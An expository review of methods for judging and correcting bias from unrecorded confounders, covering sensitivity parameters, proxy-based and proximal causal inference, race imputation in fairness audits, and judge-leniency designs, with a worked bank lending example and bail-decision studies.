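*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, by Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), surveys eleven of the many ways to measure how strong the unrecorded variables are relative to the recorded ones, and proposes two tests for such measures. They imagine a long list of relevant variables and a lottery that decides which ones get recorded. If the lottery picks half the list, the recorded and unrecorded variables are alike on average, so the measure should be close to 1. They call this consistency. The measure should also be above 1 if most variables go unrecorded and below 1 if most are recorded, which they call monotonicity.

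The most widely used measure in economics, Oster's 2019 parameter delta, fails both tests. Delta compares how closely the unrecorded and recorded variables are related to the treatment, after scaling each set by its effect on the outcome. In the version that researchers use, the analyst first removes from the unrecorded variables whatever the recorded ones can predict. Because this step treats the two sets differently, delta can approach any number, even when the lottery picks exactly half the list. Researchers commonly treat a delta of 1 as the cutoff between fragile and robust results. Diegert and colleagues found 12 papers that calculated delta in the top five economics journals in 2024 and 2025.

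An earlier version of delta passes the first test but can move in the wrong direction. If all the variables are equally correlated and two thirds of them go unrecorded, this version approaches 0.5, which suggests that the unrecorded variables matter less than the recorded ones. In the same case, the measure r_X, which divides the spread in treatment due to unrecorded variables by the spread due to recorded ones, approaches 2. Both r_X and Cinelli and Hazlett's measure pass the two tests, although the proof for Cinelli and Hazlett's measure covers only variables that are equally and weakly correlated.

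Diegert and colleagues also chose at random which of 22 variables to hide in data from a study of voting in the United States. The values of r_X clustered around 1 when half the variables were hidden. Delta varied widely and tended to be larger when most variables were recorded than when most were hidden. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a real bank does not choose at random which variables to record.

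A different weakness affects studies whose recorded variables are imperfect substitutes for U, as when a poverty index stands in for a person's whole social position. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, constructed two studies with similar estimated effects, which U would have to be almost equally strong to remove (robustness values of 0.833 and 0.838). In the first study, however, the recorded variable predicted the exposure much better. For a linear model, they show that:

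bias = effect of U on the outcome × error in the recorded substitute × (slope of exposure on the substitute / remaining variance of exposure)

The last factor is observable, and the larger it is, the more bias the same flaw in the substitute causes. The formula assumes that the exposure and the substitute are related only through U. In the first study, which was more exposed to bias, the recorded variable also explained less than 1% of the remaining variation in the outcome, compared with about 54% in the second. It would therefore be a very weak benchmark for U's effect on the outcome in the first study.

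Dalal and colleagues applied this reasoning to smoking in the United States. Age, race, education and poverty predicted men's smoking status with an AUC of 0.61 in 1971–74 and about 0.70 in 2015–16. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer from recent data are more sensitive to unrecorded differences in social position than estimates from older data.

### A comparison with an experiment

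Benchmarks are hard to check because the true effect is usually unknown. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) covers a case where it was known. Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of computers, while other users could choose to turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effects from the users who made their own choice, then compared those estimates with the experiment's results.

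| | General performance | Outcome the feature targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from users who chose | Matched the experiment | 54% fall |
| Result of the experiment | Very small increase | 43% fall |
| Strength of U needed to reduce the estimate to zero | 1.31% | 74.8% |
| Strongest recorded influence on the outcome | 2.3% | 0.26% |
| Apparent robustness | Fragile | Very robust |

The accurate estimate looked fragile because the effect was so small that even a weak unmeasured variable, U, could have cancelled it, while the inaccurate one looked robust because the effect was large. The recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome so poorly that Young and Dillon used a stronger benchmark from the general outcome. A U of that strength would have changed the estimate by only about one percentage point, but the actual error was about eleven points.

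Young and Dillon think that an important variable was missing, although they could not identify it. One warning sign was that the recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome barely better than chance among computers with the feature (an AUC of 0.54). When recorded variables explain so little, using them as a benchmark can understate how strong the missing variable might be.

The analysis correctly concluded that U could not plausibly eliminate the effect, and the experiment confirmed the effect's direction. But anyone trying to remove a bias also needs to know its size. An auditor might show that no plausible U could explain all of a 20-point approval gap, even though differential treatment accounted for only 10 points. Correcting for all 20 would then be an overcorrection. Young and Dillon recommend also testing estimates against values other than zero, such as the effect at which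 a treatment would no longer be worth its cost.

This was a single product release. Also, estimates that look fragile are sometimes wrong. Young and Dillon note that in a well-known set of job training data, the estimates that looked most fragile were also the furthest from the experimental results.

### What knowledge of the decision process adds

Benchmarking is still worth doing because it makes arguments about U more specific. A critic of the New York study has to name something that matters more than twice as much as a uniform, and a defender of the catheter study has to explain why doctors noticed almost nothing beyond the chart. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) offers a version simple enough for readers to apply to a published linear regression, if the regression has no interactions between variables.

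Benchmarks are better evidence that a result is fragile than that it is robust. If most recorded variables are stronger than the breakdown point, it is hard to argue that every unrecorded one is weaker, but U could still be stronger even if all the recorded variables are weaker. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) therefore cautions against using benchmarks to rule out confounding, and finds them most useful when researchers already know a good deal about which variables matter.

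For a bank, much of that knowledge comes from how its loan officers work. An analyst can ask what officers learn outside the file, how often it changes a decision, and which recorded variable it most resembles. If officers phone every applicant and often overrule the credit score afterwards, the effect of a steady job is a poor guide to how strongly those calls influence decisions. If they decide from the file alone, it is easier to defend a low upper limit on the strength of the unrecorded variable.

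Officers can say more about their decisions than about whether the people they refused would have repaid. An officer accused of discrimination also has a reason to exaggerate how much the phone calls revealed. Before using officers' accounts to cap the variable's strength, the analyst should check them against other evidence, such as call logs or written instructions.

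## Using proxies for the unrecorded variable

An analyst can use officers' notes and call logs to check what officers say about their decisions, and also as proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about an unrecorded one (U). For example, a loan file may not contain the signed contract that an officer saw, but a favourable note is more likely to appear in the file of an applicant who had one. An analyst who knows enough about how an imperfect proxy relates to U can sometimes use it to answer a question that the other records leave open.

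### A note in the file

Suppose that the officer in the lending example writes a note on every applicant. In both groups, the note is positive for 80% of applicants who have the good sign and 20% of those who lack it. The bank finds positive notes for 56% of group A and 44% of group B. If *s* is the share of a group with the sign, then:

share of positive notes = 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.6*s*

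This gives *s* = 60% for group A and 40% for group B, as in World 1, where the officer acts on the sign. The auditor can repeat the calculation for approved and refused applicants separately. In World 1, 80% of approved applicants and 20% of refused ones have positive notes, so every approved applicant had the sign and no refused applicant did. The officer therefore applied the same rule to both groups.

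Treating the note as just another covariate would not lead to this conclusion. Among applicants with a positive note, the officer approves 86% of group A and 73% of group B. Among those with a negative note, the officer approves 27% and 14%. The gap is now 13 points instead of 20, but in World 1 none of it comes from differential treatment. In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016), Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen credit Greenland with showing in 1980 that adjusting for a yes-or-no proxy of this kind generally reduces confounding, but the adjustment does not remove it.

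The correction works only if the auditor knows the figures of 80% and 20%, perhaps from interviewing a sample of applicants. It also assumes that the note describes the sign and not the decision. Suppose the officer in World 2, who favours group A, writes each note after deciding and gives a positive one to 80% of approved applicants and 20% of refused ones. The share of positive notes is again 56% in group A and 44% in group B, and every other number in the records also matches World 1. An auditor who assumed that the notes described the sign would wrongly conclude that the officer was unbiased.

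Prejudice can also enter the notes. If 60% of group B had the sign, but the officer gave a positive note to only 60% of those who had it and 20% of those who didn't, 44% of the group's notes would be positive. An auditor who assumed that the usual 80% of people with the sign got a positive note would conclude that only 40% of group B had it. The auditor can use time stamps to check whether an officer wrote the note before the decision, but not whether the officer had already made up their mind.

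### Two proxies with different roles

Proximal causal inference uses two proxies, and the analyst does not need to know how accurate either one is. It grew partly out of negative controls, which epidemiologists use to detect confounding. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) gives traumatic injuries and cancer screenings as examples. If a drug cannot prevent injuries but the patients who take it have fewer of them, those patients probably differ from the others in some unrecorded way, such as how careful they are.

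Kuroki and Pearl (2014) showed that an analyst with two independent proxies can sometimes recover their error rates and use those rates to correct for U. Miao and colleagues (*Biometrika*, 2018) proved that the analyst can often find the causal effect without knowing the error rates. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) turned this result into a general framework and extended it to treatments that change over time.

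No proxy can show how applicants without the sign would repay in World 1, because the officer lends to none of them. Suppose instead that the 600 approved applicants in group A include 480 with the sign and 120 without it. People with the sign still default 10% of the time and those without it 30%, so the group's true risk is still 18%, but the default rate among its approved applicants is 14%.

A colleague also meets each applicant and either recommends approval or does not. The bank sees the following:

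| Group A | Positive notes | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, with a recommendation (300) | 74% | 12% |
| Approved, without a recommendation (300) | 62% | 16% |
| All applicants (1,000) | 56% | Unknown |

The share of positive notes is 12 points lower in one set of approved applicants than in the other, and the default rate is 4 points higher. Among all applicants, the share of positive notes is 6 points lower still, so the default rate should be another 2 points higher, or 18%, which is the true risk.

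This extrapolation is valid only if the proxies meet two conditions. The recommendation (Z) is the decision-side proxy. It may influence the decision, but among people with the same decision and the same U, it must be unrelated to repayment. The note (W) is the outcome-side proxy. It may be related to repayment, but among people with the same U, it must be unrelated to both the recommendation and the decision. In symbols, with ⊥ meaning "is independent of":

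Z ⊥ Y\* | D, U, X

W ⊥ (Z, D) | U, X

U and the recorded covariates must also account for all the confounding, and applicants must have some chance of approval at every value of U.

The general method replaces the straight line with a bridge function, *h*, which gives each value of the note a number. The analyst chooses these numbers so that their average matches the default rate for approved applicants with and without a recommendation:

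default rate given D = 1 and Z = *z* = Σ *h*(*w*) × P(W = *w* | D = 1, Z = *z*)

For the figures in the table, this means:

0.74 × *h*(positive) + 0.26 × *h*(negative) = 12%

0.62 × *h*(positive) + 0.38 × *h*(negative) = 16%

The solution is about 3.3% for a positive note and 36.7% for a negative one. These values average to 10% among people with the sign, 80% of whom have positive notes, and to 30% among people without it. They therefore give the right average for any mixture of the two groups, although they are not themselves default rates. For all applicants in group A, the average is 0.56 × 3.3% + 0.44 × 36.7% = 18%. The analyst can calculate this without observing U or knowing how accurate the notes are.

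Analysts can also build a bridge function from the decision-side proxy and use it to reweight the approved applicants. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) describes both versions and uses them to recover the whole distribution of outcomes. A bank could do the same for the amount lost on each loan.

The same equations can measure differential treatment if group replaces the decision and the decision replaces repayment. The colleague's recommendation would then be unsuitable because the officer may act on it, so the auditor would need a proxy that the officer never saw. The note would also have to be equally accurate for both groups.

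### What completeness requires

The calculation also assumes completeness, which roughly means that the proxies reflect every way in which U varies. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues explain that when all the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as U. A yes-or-no note is enough if applicants either have a contract or don't, but not if the officer distinguishes between a large contract, a small one and none. In that case, the bank could still solve the two equations and get a single default rate, but the rate would generally be wrong and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

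Miao and colleagues point out that an analyst can check part of this condition by testing whether the two proxies are related among people who received the same decision. If U has only two values and the proxies are yes-or-no, this check is sufficient. But nobody can count the values of an unrecorded variable, so the full condition can't be tested. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) concludes that judging whether the condition is plausible depends on knowledge of the subject.

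Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues also describe a version whose completeness condition involves only recorded variables and can be tested. The analyst must then assume from the outset that a suitable bridge function exists. This assumption cannot be tested, because it concerns people with the same value of the unrecorded variable U.

### Two medical applications

*Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used proxies to estimate how many people in an HIV prevention trial would have become infected on a placebo. The trial compared injected cabotegravir with a daily pill in about 4,500 people. It had no placebo group because withholding effective prevention would have been hard to justify. Another trial had given a placebo to about 900 people, of whom 3.0% became infected within a year. But that trial recruited in different places, and neither trial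 recorded how much HIV was circulating around each participant.

The outcome-side proxy was whether a participant had gonorrhoea or chlamydia at the start. These infections share causes with HIV but should not affect which trial a person joined. The decision-side proxy was whether the participant lived in Latin America. Song and colleagues rejected chlamydia alone as a proxy because it had no statistically significant association with region.

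Ordinary adjustment for recorded characteristics gave an estimated placebo infection rate of about 3% a year. Five versions of the proximal method gave rates from 4.3% to 5.5%. The actual rate among people who received cabotegravir was 0.41%. The drug therefore prevented about 86% of infections by the ordinary estimate and 90% to 93% by the proximal ones.

The estimate of exactly how well cabotegravir works therefore depends on the proxies, but the finding that it works does not. The five versions are not independent checks on one another, because they all use the same two proxies. Region might also affect infection in another way, such as through access to preventive drugs, which many people in the placebo group were taking.

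Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied the method to the intensive care data on right heart catheters. Using ordinary regression, they estimated that the catheter shortened survival over the first 30 days by an average of 1.25 days (standard error 0.28). The proximal method gave an estimated reduction of 1.80 days (standard error 0.43).

The choice of proxies makes this estimate less convincing. Four blood measurements were strongly related to both treatment and survival. The researchers considered each equally suitable as a treatment-side or outcome-side proxy, and assigned the roles by the strength of these relationships. Blood acidity became an outcome-side proxy, which requires that it did not influence the decision to use a catheter except through the patient's underlying condition, but a doctor who saw the test result could easily have acted on it.

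### What happens when the proxies are flawed

Weak proxies make the estimates unstable. In the table for group A, the recommendation changes the share of positive notes by 12 points. If sampling error adds 0.4 points to the 4-point difference in default rates, the estimate for the whole group rises by about 0.4 points. If the recommendation changed the share by only 1.2 points, the same error would raise the estimate by 4 points.

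A proxy that directly affects the decision causes a different problem. If the officer approves exactly the applicants with a positive note, the bank cannot learn how default varies with the notes, because every approved applicant has a positive one. If the officer only leans on the note, the equations usually still have a solution, but it is wrong. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) warns that researchers often judge a proxy's validity from knowledge of the field, which can be subjective and unreliable.

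Some recent methods tolerate invalid proxies. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) shows that, in its model, the effect is identifiable if fewer than half of the decision-side proxies are invalid, even when the analyst doesn't know which ones. This helps when proxies fail for unrelated reasons, but if a bank takes all its proxies from one officer's notes, they could all be invalid because they reflect the decision. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) instead uses sensitivity parameters to represent how far the proxies depart from their assumed roles, so the analyst can see how the estimate changes.

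Proxies can also produce bounds without assuming completeness. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2026) shows how to do this with one proxy. In group A, 68% of approved applicants and 38% of refused ones have positive notes. Positive notes are therefore 0.56 times as common among refused applicants as among approved ones, and negative notes are 1.94 times as common. Under the method's assumptions, the refused applicants' default risk is between 0.56 and 1.94 times the approved applicants' 14%. This puts the group's overall risk between 12% and 19%, compared with worst-case bounds of 8% to 48%.

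The note must still be unrelated to the decision among people with the same U. A bridge function with no negative values must also exist, but the analyst doesn't have to find it. The numbers 3.3% and 36.7% meet this requirement.

The corresponding requirement for the recommendation fails in this example because the only bridge function that fits the recommendation has a negative value. In effect, the method assumes that refused applicants are no more unusual than approved applicants with or without a recommendation. Bounds based on the recommendation alone put the refused applicants' default risk between 12% and 16%, the lowest and highest rates among approved applicants. The true figure is 24%, because 70% of refused applicants lack the sign.

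Ghassami and colleagues applied decision-side bounds of this type to the catheter data. With a measure of blood oxygen as the proxy, they estimated that the catheter shortened survival by between 0.09 and 2.25 days. Allowing for sampling error widened the range to between 2.74 fewer days and 0.40 more, which includes zero. The more confident estimates of harm therefore depend partly on assuming completeness.

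In their simulations, when U had seven categories and the proxies had three, the decision-side bounds contained the true value in only 62% of datasets, compared with 98% for the outcome-side bounds. Analysts can still use such bounds as one input to a larger evaluation. Guerdan and colleagues include proxy-based assumptions among those that their method for comparing a model with past human decisions can use.

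### Text as a source of proxies

Case notes, emails and call transcripts may mention details that the database has no field for, and a language model can turn these into proxies. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) proposes taking two separate pieces of text from before the decision and using a different language model to infer the unrecorded variable from each. Neither model needs examples labelled with the variable's true value.

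The texts must be separate because the method requires the two proxies to be independent among people with the same U. If both models were applied to the same note, an ambiguous phrase could cause errors in both proxies. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and partly synthetic data built from real clinical notes, and found that its estimates had little bias. They also proposed a check on how strongly the two proxies are related, which can flag unsuitable pairs but can't prove that a pair is valid.

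A bank could apply one model to a branch employee's email and another to the transcript of a later phone call. This would not help if both came from people who already knew what the officer wanted to do.

### The dispute over the deconfounder

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proposed a way to adjust for U without collecting additional proxies. The method, called the deconfounder, applies when many causes, such as ten drugs that doctors prescribe to the same patients, may affect one outcome. Sicker patients tend to receive more drugs, so the pattern of prescriptions carries information about how sick each patient was.

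The analyst first fits a factor model, which explains the correlations between the drugs patients receive through a few hidden factors, then estimates each patient's values for these factors and adjusts for them as if they had been recorded. The method assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the outcome and only one of the drugs, because such a variable would not create correlations between drugs.

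*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) replied with counterexamples and a proof that the effects are not identifiable in general. A simple linear model illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that each drug A₁, A₂ and so on has an effect β₁, β₂ and so on, and that illness, U, has an effect γ:

outcome = β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + γU + noise

The factor model estimates illness as a weighted sum of the drugs, c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + …. A regression of the outcome on the drugs estimates β₁ + γc₁ for the first drug, β₂ + γc₂ for the second, and so on. The factor model provides the weights c₁ and c₂, but the data do not determine γ. A drug with a large benefit and a drug with none can therefore produce the same records. Adding the estimated illness to the regression doesn't help, because it is a weighted sum of drugs the regression already includes.

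With a very large number of drugs, the prescriptions might reveal illness exactly, but then each combination of drugs would correspond to a single level of illness, and the analyst could not compare equally ill patients across all the combinations of interest. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen published further counterexamples. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart argued that ordinary regression needs weaker assumptions than the deconfounder to deal with this kind of confounding.

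Wang and Blei later developed a version of their method that treats some of the causes as proxies and identifies the effects of the others under additional conditions. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* recommends a similar remedy, adding proxies to the data. The critics were right about the general claim, because correlations among causes can reveal that a hidden factor exists but cannot by themselves show how strongly it affects the outcome.

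### Proxy outcomes

A proxy can also stand in for the missing outcome rather than for U. For example, when a bank refuses an applicant, a credit bureau may still know whether that applicant defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such a proxy when it is available for everyone. Their key assumption is that the proxy agrees with the true outcome equally often among approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

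Suppose that card and loan outcomes agree for 90% of approved applicants in the original lending example, and that 20% of refused applicants in group A defaulted on a card. If the agreement rate is the same for refused applicants, the two outcomes differ for 10% of them, so their default risk on the loan is between 10% and 30%. The overall risk in group A is then between 10% and 18%, a much narrower range than the worst-case bounds of 6% to 46%. Both worlds are still possible, at the two ends of the narrower range.

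The bank can measure agreement among approved applicants, but it can't check whether the rate is the same among refused ones. The rate might differ because a refused applicant could miss card payments when the loan doesn't arrive, or could have a card with such a small limit that repayment is easy. If the agreement rate among refused applicants were only 80%, their default risk could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Card outcomes are also missing for people whom card companies refused, so the proxy may have its own selective labels.

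In medicine, researchers have used later health and total medical spending as proxy outcomes, although spending can understate the needs of patients with poor access to care. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) shows that, under additional assumptions, biased proxies can identify a treatment's effect even when no one's true outcome is observed.

### When group membership is missing

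US law generally prevents lenders from asking about race on applications for loans other than mortgages. Auditors and regulators therefore often estimate an applicant's race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

The method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group and updates it using the person's address. Suppose 30% of people with a particular surname belong to group B, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the odds of belonging to group B rise from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of 56%. This calculation assumes that surname and address are independent within each group.

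An auditor might then assign each person to the more likely group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed that this thresholding can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose half of the 2,000 applicants in the lending example live in the North, where 80% belong to group A, and half live in the South, where 20% do. The true approval rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B. These rates could arise if the officer responds directly to group, or if the officer responds only to neighbourhood and approves 67% of applicants in the North and 33% in the South.

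| Estimate of the approval gap | Officer responds to group | Officer responds to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Assign everyone to the likelier group | 12 points | 33 points |
| Weight people by their group probabilities | 7 points | 20 points |
| Regress approval on the probability of being in group A | 20 points | 56 points |

Thresholding hides part of the gap between the groups if the officer responds to group, because it mixes members of both. It exaggerates the gap if the officer responds to neighbourhood, because it then compares the two neighbourhoods. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that thresholding generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting people by their probabilities tended to understate it. The weighted estimate is correct only if approval and group are unrelated,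 on average, among people with the same proxy values.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used the weighted and regression estimates as the two ends of a range. In the lending example, the true gap lies between them in both columns. This holds when, on average, group A has an advantage within neighbourhoods and people in each group have an advantage if their neighbourhood has more members of group A.

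The US tax authority does not record race. Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from names and addresses and found that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. To check the assumptions behind this range, they used North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The disparity came mainly from a difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. The result is strong evidence of unequal audit rates, but it does not show that anyone chose taxpayers for audit because of their race.

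Without such conditions, an auditor can still calculate bounds. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) studies cases where one dataset links the proxy to decisions and another links it to group membership. In the lending example, the bank knows how many people it approved in each neighbourhood, and a census shows how many residents belong to each group.

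Suppose the officer responds to group, so the bank approves 560 of the 1,000 applicants in the North and 440 of the 1,000 in the South. The North has 800 applicants from group A, of whom the bank must have approved between 360 and 560. The South has 200 applicants from group A, and the bank could have approved any number of them. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 36% and 76%. Because the bank approved 1,000 people in total, group B's rate is between 24% and 64%. The gap could be anywhere from 28 points in favour of group B to 52 points in favour of group A.

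A more accurate proxy narrows this range considerably. If 95% of applicants in the North and 5% in the South belonged to group A, the same officer would approve 590 people in the North and 410 in the South. The gap in approval rates would then be between 8 and 28 percentage points in favour of group A. The auditor could tell that group A had the higher approval rate without knowing any applicant's group.

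Guessed groups also cause problems when a developer uses them to correct a model. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, studied models meant to give both groups the same distribution of predictions when a person's group is unavailable at the time of use. They found that guessing each person's group and applying that group's correction generally fails. Their alternative uses the person's probability of belonging to each group.

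Guessing an applicant's group from their neighbourhood does not remove the bias. In the two-neighbourhood example, if the officer responds to group, a developer who treats everyone in the South as group B sees approval rates of 56% in the North and 44% in the South. Raising every Southern applicant's chance of approval by 12 points makes these rates equal. But it also helps members of group A in the South and misses members of group B in the North, so the true gap between the groups is still about 13 points.

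## Using differences between decision-makers and newly collected outcomes

Whether an applicant gets a loan can depend on which officer reviews the application. If a bank assigns applications more or less at random, strict and lenient officers see similar applicants, so the lenient officers' loans show whether some of the people strict officers reject would have repaid. Much of the research using this approach studies bail hearings, because courts often rotate judges through them and the judges differ widely in how many defendants they release.

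### What a lenient officer reveals

Suppose the bank in the lending example hires a second, more lenient officer and assigns each application to one of the two officers at random. Of every 1,000 group A applicants each officer reviews, the original officer approves 600 and the new one approves 800. In World 1, where officers act on a good sign that the file doesn't record, the lenient officer approves the 600 people who have the sign and 200 who lack it. In World 2, where the sign plays no part, the 800 people the lenient officer approves all have a 10% risk.

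| Group A, per 1,000 applicants | Approved | Defaults in World 1 | Defaults in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original officer | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Lenient officer | 800 | 120 | 80 |
| Difference | 200 | 60 | 20 |

Of the additional 200 borrowers, 30% default in World 1 and 10% in World 2. The bank can see which rate occurred, so its records now fit only one of the two worlds.

In this calculation, the officer's identity serves as an instrumental variable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) sets out three conditions for this. Officers must differ in how readily they approve people with the same record. Among people with the same record, the assignment of officers must be unrelated to the unrecorded variable (U) and to the true outcome, which a lottery guarantees. The officer must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision.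 Chen and colleagues treat this last condition as automatic, but it can fail, for example if lenient officers also phone borrowers who fall behind and help them catch up.

Chen and colleagues also show when the data fix the average risk of everyone with the same record. With two officers, their formula is:

risk = difference in defaults per applicant / difference in approval rates

In World 1, this gives (12% − 6%) / (80% − 60%) = 30%, which is the risk of the additional borrowers. Group A's true risk is 18%. The formula gives the average risk only if the effect of leniency on a person's chance of approval is unrelated to that person's risk. Suppose the original officer approved 80% of applicants with the sign and 30% of those without it, and the lenient officer approved 100% and 50%. Leniency would then raise everyone's chance of approval by 20 percentage points, and the formula would give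 (12% − 8.4%) / 20% = 18%. Real officers are unlikely to behave this way, because leniency mostly benefits borderline applicants. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong and derive bounds for cases where it fails.

The bounds rely on random assignment, which gives both officers applicants with the same average risk. The original officer's decisions limit group A's risk to between 6% and 46%. In World 1, the lenient officer's decisions limit it to between 12% and 32%, because 12% of applicants default and another 20% have no outcome. The true risk must lie in both ranges, which rules out World 2's risk of 10%. In World 2, the lenient officer's range is 8% to 28%, so the bounds alone don't exclude a risk of 18%. To exclude it, the auditor would have to add the premise that a lenient officer in World 1 could not have approved 800 people with so few defaults.

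This evidence takes little extra effort to gather where a bank already assigns applications at random. Many banks instead route them by branch or loan size, and would lose some specialisation by switching to random assignment.

### Do decision-makers rank cases alike?

The 30% figure for the additional borrowers depends on the assumption, which economists call monotonicity, that the lenient officer approves everyone the original officer would have approved, plus 200 more. If the lenient officer in World 1 instead ignores the sign and approves 800 people at random, 18% of them, or 144, default. Subtracting the original officer's 60 defaults leaves 84 for the 200 additional loans, a rate of 42%, although no applicant has a risk above 30%. The bounds remain correct because they do not depend on monotonicity.

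Judges and loan officers probably do not all rank cases in the same order. One loan officer may trust a signed contract while another trusts a confident manner on the phone. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* models judges who differ in their preferences, in their prior beliefs, and in how they observe and interpret evidence. The paper examines average monotonicity, a weaker condition than a shared ranking. It requires that, for every defendant, the judges who would release that defendant are at least as lenient on average as those who would not. The paper shows how this condition can fail even when there are only two types of defendant. It can fail in more ways when judges weigh several characteristics differently.

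### Contraction

Contraction, which *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced, uses lenient decision-makers to compare a model with stricter ones. It has four steps:

1. The analyst takes the cases of a lenient decision-maker and keeps only the people whom that decision-maker selected, since their outcomes are on record.
2. The model ranks these people by predicted risk.
3. The analyst removes the riskiest until the number left matches the selection rate of a stricter decision-maker.
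4. The analyst counts the bad outcomes among those left and compares the total with the stricter decision-maker's.

In the lending example, the analyst starts with the lenient officer's 800 borrowers in group A. The model cannot rank them using the recorded data, so it removes 200 at random. In World 1, the remaining 600 include 90 defaults, compared with 60 for the original officer, who evidently had information that the model lacks. In World 2, both totals are 60. Contraction would therefore let the analyst rule out the false world.

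Contraction still overstates the model's performance. If the model chose 600 people from all 1,000 applicants in World 1, 108 of them would default. The figure of 90 is lower because the lenient officer had already refused 200 people without the sign. Contraction measures how the model performs after a lenient human has screened the cases, so a bank that plans to dismiss its officers should expect worse results.

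Contraction also can't evaluate a model that would select more people than the most lenient decision-maker did. Mathioudakis's *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* proposes a calculation that works at any level of leniency. But it assumes that judges see only the recorded characteristics and estimate risk from them in the same way, so it doesn't handle judges' use of unrecorded information, as contraction was meant to.

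### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, which the paper counts as crime. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the detention rate, or reduced the detention rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

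The simulation released some defendants whom judges had detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if freed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in these outcomes from released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, so the headline figures assume no unrecorded confounding.

They checked this assumption in two ways. The first relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, let the algorithm choose whom else to detain, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. The algorithm still did better, and this comparison didn't require guessing how detained defendants would have behaved. They also repeated the simulation assuming that detained defendants were riskier than their records suggested. The gains shrank but did not disappear, even when they assumed that every detained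 defendant would have failed to appear.

These checks make it hard to argue that judges' private information outweighs the algorithm's advantage in predicting failures to appear, but they do not show that the judges were trying to predict the same outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care more about violent crime or racial inequity, and report that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. A later analysis of the same data by UChicago Crime Lab (2024) allows that release decisions may reflect judges' own preferences or unrecorded information, and tests whether the decisions still show systematic mistakes in predicting risk.

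### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released every defendant, the outcomes would show the average risk in each group. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates those averages using data on 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among cases heard at the same court and time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

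They wanted to know how much of this gap remained between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that they would behave the same way if released. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being rearrested before trial. Nobody can sort detained defendants by what they would have done, but average risk in each group is enough for the calculation. For a given judge and group:

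release rate among those who would behave = share released who behaved / (1 − average risk)

In World 1 of the lending example, the equivalent calculation for group A is 54% / (1 − 18%) = 66%. A similar formula gives the rate among defendants who would misbehave. Arnold and colleagues averaged the racial gaps in the two rates, weighting them by how common each kind of defendant was.

The study estimated average misconduct risk by plotting each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extending the curve to a release rate of 100%. The estimated risk was 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. This difference explained part of the 6.8-point gap in release rates, but 4.2 points remained. When the extension used a straight line or a quadratic curve instead, 5.4 points remained.

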